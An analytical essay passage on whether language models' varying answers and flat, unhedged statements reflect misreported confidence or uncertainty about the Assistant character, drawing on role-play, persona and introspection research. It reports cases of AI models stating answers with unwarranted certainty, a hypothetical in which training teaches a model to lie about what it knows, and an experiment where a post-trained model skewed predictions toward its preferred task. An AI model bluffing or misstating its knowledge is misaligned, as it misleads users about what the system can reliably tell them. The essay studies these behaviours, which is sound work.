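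Hofweber and colleagues also argue that a model that aims at truth ought to have coherent credences. Suppose its credence is 0.7 that the station opened in 1912 and 0.6 that it didn't. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the total squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if the station opened in 1912, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it didn't. The coherent credences are more accurate either way. In their view, a model with incoherent credences is irrational, but it still has credences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) instead treats coherence as one of the requirements for a belief-like representation, though not enough to identify one by itself.

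The shares of ten sampled answers add up to 100% whether or not the model believes anything, so resampling can test coherence only by comparing different questions. If the model, asked when the station opened, answers 1912 60% of the time, 1913 30% of the time and 1908 10% of the time, it should say "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether the station opened before 1913. In a related test of stated probabilities, Yamin and colleagues found that language models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical model trained on the same medical data.

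According to the argument about truth, base models have no beliefs, yet sample agreement tracks accuracy best in these models. Post-trained models may have beliefs, but their training has changed the spread of their answers. It is also unclear whether such beliefs would belong to the network or to the Assistant.

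## Two readings of the gap: miscalibration or uncertainty about the assistant character

If the beliefs behind an answer could belong to either the network or the Assistant, the ten replies about the railway station have two possible explanations. The model may be misreporting its own confidence, or the network may be uncertain what the Assistant will say, even though every version of the Assistant it might write is sure of the year.

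### Two arguments from the same replies

The misreport reading goes like this:

1. The share of samples that give an answer shows how confident the model is in it, so the model is about 60% confident in 1912.
2. A flat "It opened in 1912" expresses near-certainty.
3. The confidence and the statement belong to the same subject.
4. So that subject speaks as if it were certain when it isn't.

The character reading starts from how the text comes about:

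1. The network's probabilities are predictions of what the Assistant will say.
2. They are split between three years, but nearly all of the probability goes to flat statements.
3. So in almost every version of the Assistant that the network might write, the Assistant is sure of the year.
4. The spread therefore belongs to the author and the certainty to the character, and neither has misreported anything.

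A novelist may be unsure whether a stationmaster should say 1912 or 1913 but still write the character as certain. Different drafts would then give different years, and the stationmaster would state the year without hedging each time.

In symbols, let $A$ be the answer and $C$ the version of the Assistant that gives it. The entropy of the answers then splits in the same way as it did for different wordings of a question:

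$$H(A) = I(A;C) + H(A \mid C)$$

Here $I(A;C)$ is the uncertainty about which version of the character is answering, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty left within a version. On the character reading, each version names a single year, so $H(A \mid C)$ is zero and $I(A;C)$ is the full 0.90 nats. On the misreport reading, there is only one version, so $I(A;C)$ is zero and $H(A \mid C)$ is the full 0.90 nats. Resampling measures only the sum of the two terms, so more samples can't show which reading is correct.

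Nobody seems to have published the character reading as an explanation of stated confidence. It is an inference from work on role-play, which is mostly about deception and personality.

### Twenty questions, boiling water and 3 + 5

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that keeps many possible characters in play and narrows them down as a dialogue goes on. The paper illustrates this with twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object and sticks to it, but a model doesn't pick one unless it can write it down where the user can't see. Instead, it gives each yes or no to fit its earlier answers. When the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

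Regenerating a reply is resampling, so the game closely parallels the example of the three years. The important difference is that the game never had an object for the model to be right or wrong about, whereas the station opened in a particular year whatever the model writes.

Shanahan and colleagues come closest to discussing confidence when they consider falsehoods that a model asserts with apparent confidence. In their example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. They explain that the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. In their view, the model has no beliefs of its own, so it can neither make an honest mistake nor lie. But this model would presumably say "France" in all ten samples, so the example explains a confident error in which the answers don't vary.

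They also remark that a helpful and knowledgeable person would either know the right answer or admit to not knowing. This is a problem for the character reading, because a network that has not learned the date and is writing an honest Assistant should write "I'm not sure". The reading must also explain why the character is sure. The most likely explanation is that training produced a confident character, through documents whose writers had looked up their dates and reward models that penalize hedging.

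Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Marks and colleagues extend that account to post-trained models with their persona selection model. On this view, pre-training teaches the network to write many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves.

They separate an author's ignorance from a character's mistake by imagining a story in which a character says water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may be unable to do better, perhaps because of the same false belief, or may have some other purpose, such as sending a coded message. They think when an AI assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the network itself probably lacks the right answer.

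Another of their examples points the other way. Someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, then reversed itself and apologized. Their best guess is that the network predicts both that the Assistant will answer "No" to simple sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and that it will be knowledgeable, but fails to combine the two predictions. If so, the Assistant's answers could vary even when the network can easily do the arithmetic. A habit of starting with "No" would also explain the episode, without any appeal to a character.

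### Whose ignorance the spread reflects

Let $P(t)$ be the probability that the network's information gives to the station having opened in year $t$, and let $m(a \mid t)$ be the probability that the Assistant, as the network portrays it, would say $a$ if $t$ were the true year. The answer distribution is then

$$q(a) = \sum_t m(a \mid t)\,P(t)$$

The table shows two ways to get the familiar split.

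| | Network lacks the date | Network has the date, but portrays a fallible Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Network's information on 1912, 1913, 1908 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| What the Assistant would say | The true year, whichever it is | 1912, 1913 or 1908, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Answer distribution | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| How often the top answer is right on such questions | About 60%, if the information is calibrated | Nearly always |

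The bottom row gives a way to test for the difference. If much of the spread came from mistakes that the network writes on purpose, the most frequent answer would be right more often than its share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, for short factual answers, accuracy roughly matches this share in base models and is often lower than it in post-trained models. So deliberate mistakes probably account for little of the spread on trivia.

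This makes the character reading much less dramatic. If the Assistant is supposed to know when stations opened, then uncertainty about what it would say is the same as uncertainty about when the station opened, so the 60% still measures the network's information about the station. The character reading instead disputes the third premise of the misreport argument, that the 60% and the flat statement belong to the same subject.

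The formula assumes that the network has information about the world that doesn't depend on the character. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found this to be partly true. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers in the activations of Gemma 3 27B, then made the model process scripted conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one script, the model talks about chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy, and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, the probe still separated true from false answers on basic science, and the model still answered 95% of those questions correctly, compared with 99% without a conversation. On questions about chakras, the probe's classifications reversed, and accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero.

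In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's verdicts flipped as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story, clearly presented as fiction, changed the verdicts much less. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play rather than changes in what the model believes. A station's opening date is more like basic science than like chakras, so the network's information about it is probably much the same whichever character is speaking. On subjects where a character takes sides, the probe shows no sign of an author's opinion behind the character's.

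### What each reading predicts

Neither reading is precise enough to yield numbers, but they lead to different expectations about some experiments.

| Experiment | Misreport reading | Character reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to answer as a layman | Same knowledge, so about the same answers; any change in stated confidence is pretence | Lower stated confidence, and more of the mistakes a layman would make |
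| Ask the "1908" reply how sure it is | Less sure than a "1912" reply, even if both are inflated | As sure as a "1912" reply |
| Show the model its ten answers | It reports about 60%, if it merely lacked access to its own confidence | The Assistant learns that it contradicts itself, and becomes unsure |
| Train the Assistant to state its confidence accurately | The skill carries over to any role in which the model speaks sincerely | The Assistant becomes a more careful character, and other characters don't |

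Damani and colleagues found that the confidence a model stated in its conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%, as it would if each version of the Assistant were sure of its own year. But stated confidence is usually somewhat better than chance at identifying wrong answers, so a reply of "1908" can't sound certain purely because the model is staying in character.

### Assigned personas

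In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how a change of character affects a model's stated confidence. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice science questions from high-school to doctoral level. In one prompt, the model estimated how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and in a separate prompt it answered them. The researchers then repeated the procedure with instructions to be an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person.

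They compared each persona with the model's ordinary self by subtracting one overconfidence from the other:

$$(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})_{\text{persona}} - (\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})_{\text{self}}$$

If a model states 70% confidence when answering as itself and 90% when answering as an expert, and gets 60% right both times, it is overconfident by 10 points as itself and 30 as an expert, so the score is $30 - 10 = 20$ points. All three models had positive scores as experts and negative scores as laymen, while their accuracy stayed nearly the same. Personas defined by race, gender or age also shifted the stated confidence of Llama and Claude, often in line with stereotypes, but had little effect on GPT-4o.

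The character reading predicts the shift in confidence but not the stable accuracy. An author who writes a layman taking a doctoral physics exam should make the layman fail, yet the models did about as well when playing laymen as when playing experts. In these tests, the models' confidence depended on the character they played, but their answers came from the underlying network.

The misreport reading is also consistent with this. A person told to play an expert would sound surer without knowing any more physics, and a person told to play a layman might sound modest but still choose the right answers out of habit. To tell the readings apart, researchers would need to know whether the spread of answers changes with the persona. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so their results can't show that.

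In an earlier test, Xiong and colleagues began their prompts with "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT", and the stated confidence hardly differed. Perhaps a cautious GPT is still the usual Assistant, with the same supposed knowledge, while a layman is a different character. But the two studies also used different models and asked for confidence in different ways.

In another experiment, which involved no persona, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from SimpleQA. When the model answered ten questions and then estimated its score, its average confidence was 78%. When it only estimated its score, its confidence was 25%. Its accuracy was 36% in both cases. On an easier set, where it got 74% right, the two estimates were 78% and 75%.

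On the character reading, confidence rises because ten flat answers depict someone who knows the subject, and such a person would expect a high score. Marks and colleagues describe similar consistency in another setting, where a reply that opens by agreeing to a harmful request tends to go on to comply. But a network that only rates how well each answer fits its question, without reference to any character, could also become more confident once it has plausible answers to rate.

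### Showing the model its own answers

Using their SelfReflect metric, Kirchhof and colleagues found that models describe their answer distributions much better after reading a sample of their own answers. Both readings predict this. If the model had a confidence of 60% but no access to it, the ten answers supply the missing information. If the Assistant is a character who was sure of 1912, it learns from the ten answers that it also said 1913 and 1908, and a sensible character would then have doubts.

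A more informative test would be to give the model a forged record saying that it answered "1912" ten times out of ten, when it really did so six times. If the model can consult its own confidence, it should still show some doubt. A character whose only evidence about itself is the text in front of it should accept the record and say that it is certain. Doubt would therefore count against the simplest version of the character reading, but acceptance wouldn't prove that reading, because a model that has a degree of confidence but can't consult it would also accept the record.

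The experimenter could also change who gave the answers. Ten strangers may have learned the date independently, so their answers are evidence about the station, while ten answers from the model itself are evidence only about the model. On the misreport reading, the model's own answers should therefore make it hedge without changing the year it gives, whereas a majority of strangers answering 1913 might change that year.

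### Training the model to report

Comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones can show how post-training affects the way models express confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence in models' wording with the confidence in their token probabilities, averaged by task, model and prompt. Base models showed a weak positive association. In instruction-tuned models the correlation was −0.005, effectively zero. This fits the idea that post-training gives the model a character that sounds sure whatever the probabilities are. However, both measures were clustered near the top of their scales in the tuned models, and measures that vary so little will show little correlation even if they are related.

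Training can also improve the reports, but that doesn't settle which reading is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans warned in 2022 that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Its numbers would then match the accuracy of its answers without expressing any confidence of its own. On the character reading, the network writes a careful Assistant, and "about 60%" is part of how that character talks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, describes earlier results suggesting that stated confidence mimics the language of the training text.

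Questions that are harder for models than for people, or the reverse, can test whether a model is imitating people's confidence. Some multiplications were harder for GPT-3 than they are for people, so a model that copied a calibrated person's confidence would have been far too confident on them. A model that is calibrated on such questions must be using information about itself. Eikema and colleagues' training passes a similar test, because the hedges the model learned still matched its samples fairly well on new questions, and it could not have learned from people's habits which dates it would get wrong on a second try.

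So training can give the Assistant information about the spread of the network's answers, which is compatible with both readings. Under the misreport reading, training teaches the model to report a confidence it already had, while under the character reading, it gives the character some of the network's uncertainty.

A model could learn to report how likely its answer is to be right, or what it would say if asked again. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* treats these as separate abilities and proposes a test of whether models can anticipate their own answers. Reporting the answer distribution requires the second ability, and there is some evidence that models can acquire it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a stronger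 model trained on the same data. The result suggests that the model had access to something about itself that the training data didn't contain, but it doesn't show whether this was a belief about the world or a plan for what the Assistant would say next.

The most direct test would be to train the Assistant to state its confidence accurately and then ask the same network to answer as a ship's captain or a schoolteacher. If those characters are still sure of everything, the training changed only the Assistant, but if they hedge on questions where the network's sampled answers vary, the training changed something that the characters share.

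### Post-trained models aren't pure predictors

The character reading's first premise is that the network's probabilities are predictions. Marks and colleagues report an experiment that casts doubt on this for post-trained models. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip decides between two tasks: calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice if it lands heads, or helping to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result of the flip, so the next word is still part of the user's message, not the Assistant's reply.

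Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants with different tasks, and with the sides of the coin swapped, it consistently favoured the task that the Assistant prefers. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%, which is the right prediction for a fair coin.

The probabilities of a post-trained model can therefore contain something like a preference, even in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences itself, that it may have learned to write stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over into whatever the network writes. The experiment probably has little bearing on the split between 1912 and 1913, since nothing in training would favour either year. It matters more for how the answers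 are worded. If training created a preference for unhedged answers, the lack of hedges is not just a prediction about a confident character.

G. and Lindsey offer a broader challenge, based on their finding that post-trained models have unusually low token entropy when they write as the Assistant. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. When five models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama showed no such effect. G. and Lindsey conclude that post-training moves a model from simulating the Assistant towards being it, so that the model treats its outputs as its own actions.

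A defender of the character reading could reply that authors are least uncertain about the characters they know best. Post-training supplies a great deal of material about one character, so we should expect low entropy even from a network that is still only predicting. The entropy results alone can't rule this out.

A related study makes the reply harder to defend. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B take on 22 personas, from librarian to dragon, and judge whether it had written various summaries. For the most distinctive personas, the best predictor of these judgments was how much less surprising the text was to the persona than to the Assistant. G. also tried 22 other personas as the comparison in place of the Assistant, and none predicted the judgments as well across these cases. The Assistant therefore seems to have a special position in this model,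 which we wouldn't expect if it were just one character among many.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found evidence for both readings. They recorded the activations of three models playing 275 roles and identified the main dimensions along which the roles differed. The largest ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers, with the default Assistant at the consultants' end. The dimensions were nearly the same in the base version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model to one region of a space that existed beforehand and holds it there only loosely.

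That supports the idea that the network could write many versions of the Assistant, but the versions in this space differ in manner and personality. On ordinary chat replies, the dimensions that separate characters explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects content and grammar. An Assistant that says 1912 and one that says 1913 may be the same character as far as this method can detect. If so, it is misleading to call uncertainty about the date "uncertainty about the character".

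The work by G. and Lindsey also updates the twenty-questions example. They drew 50 replies from Llama to each of eight prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The post-trained model chose the same topic far more often than the base model did. It also seems to have made its choice before writing the first word. In one experiment, the model wrote about a food of its choice and was then asked whether someone else had written the opening of the reply. Before it answered, the researchers replaced the activations stored at the user's prompt with those from a prompt about haggis. The model then reported that the opening wasn't its own, apparently because the reply no longer matched the stored intention. The researchers could produce this error for all eight prompts, though for some only by making the replacement at the right moment.

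A model like this might name the same object every time a user regenerates the last reply in twenty questions. We would then need to measure, for each question, whether it has settled on an answer in advance. The split between 1912, 1913 and 1908 would be a sign that it hadn't settled on a year.

### A self-model that reality can correct

The online essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues against treating the Assistant as just another role. It discusses a debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey. Chalmers argued that Claude realizes the Assistant rather than role-playing it, and Lindsey asked in reply what the model is doing when it writes lines for John F. Kennedy.

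The essay's answer is that the results of the model's actions fit the assistant role better than the Kennedy role. A model that takes itself to be Kennedy can't telephone Jacqueline or sign a cheque, and it inexplicably knows every common programming language. A model that takes itself to be an AI assistant finds users, files and a Python interpreter, much as it would expect. Developers can freely choose some of the Assistant's traits, such as its name, but evidence constrains the rest. The training text contains a great deal about language models, reinforcement learning shows the model the results of its actions, and the model may be able to use its own internal states as evidence. These sources should make its picture of itself more accurate.

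If this is right, an Assistant that is sure of every date is an inaccurate self-model, which should gradually be corrected where there is feedback. A model that writes code can quickly get feedback on whether its program runs, but it rarely gets any on the year it gives for a station's opening. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect accurate confidence about programming than about railway history. Even for programming, it requires training that penalizes the model for misjudging its chances of being right, which right-or-wrong rewards do not do.

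A reader's comment on the essay distinguishes the information a network may have about language models, including the fact that they can write many characters, from the beliefs a character may have about its own situation. The commenter thinks the degree of separation between the two varies in practice and is often unclear. The distinction also applies to confidence, since a network could contain the information that its dates are unreliable while the Assistant it writes does not know this.

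### Whether both can be right, and what developers should do

The two readings conflict only if the confidence has to belong to either the network or the character, but not both. The network's information can give one year for the station a 60% probability while the character speaks with certainty. Keeling and Street asked whether a probability like that should be called a credence, and the character reading doesn't answer their question.

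It doesn't excuse the system either. Marks and colleagues describe a network that can write as two characters, Alice, who has information up to 2025, and Bob, whose information stops in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be honest, but the user would still get a false impression of what the system can tell them. Unhedged answers about the station have the same effect, no matter whose certainty they express.

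The two readings imply different fixes. If the model misreports its uncertainty, developers should train how it states its confidence. They can reward stated confidence for matching accuracy, as RLCR does, or train hedges to match the spread of the sampled answers.

On the character reading, developers should change the character the model plays. Marks and colleagues recommend adding descriptions of admirable AI characters to the training data, especially for traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable without lasting memories. Characters who half-remember thousands of dates and might give a different one in the next conversation are surely rare too. Marks and colleagues also warn that training a network on a reply teaches it what sort of character would give that reply. Training the Assistant to deny knowing instructions that it does know may therefore make it more willing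 to lie. By the same logic, rewarding an unhedged "1912" that the network has no good grounds for may produce an Assistant that bluffs about other subjects as well as railways.

A better character isn't enough by itself, because being modest doesn't give the Assistant any information about particular dates. A merely modest Assistant might put "probably" before Paris as well as before 1908. When Liu and Cohan told models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, which in effect describes a character, the models' hedges became less informative, judged by the models' own usage.

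Training on the network's own samples or success rates supplies the missing information, so I would expect the two remedies to work best together.
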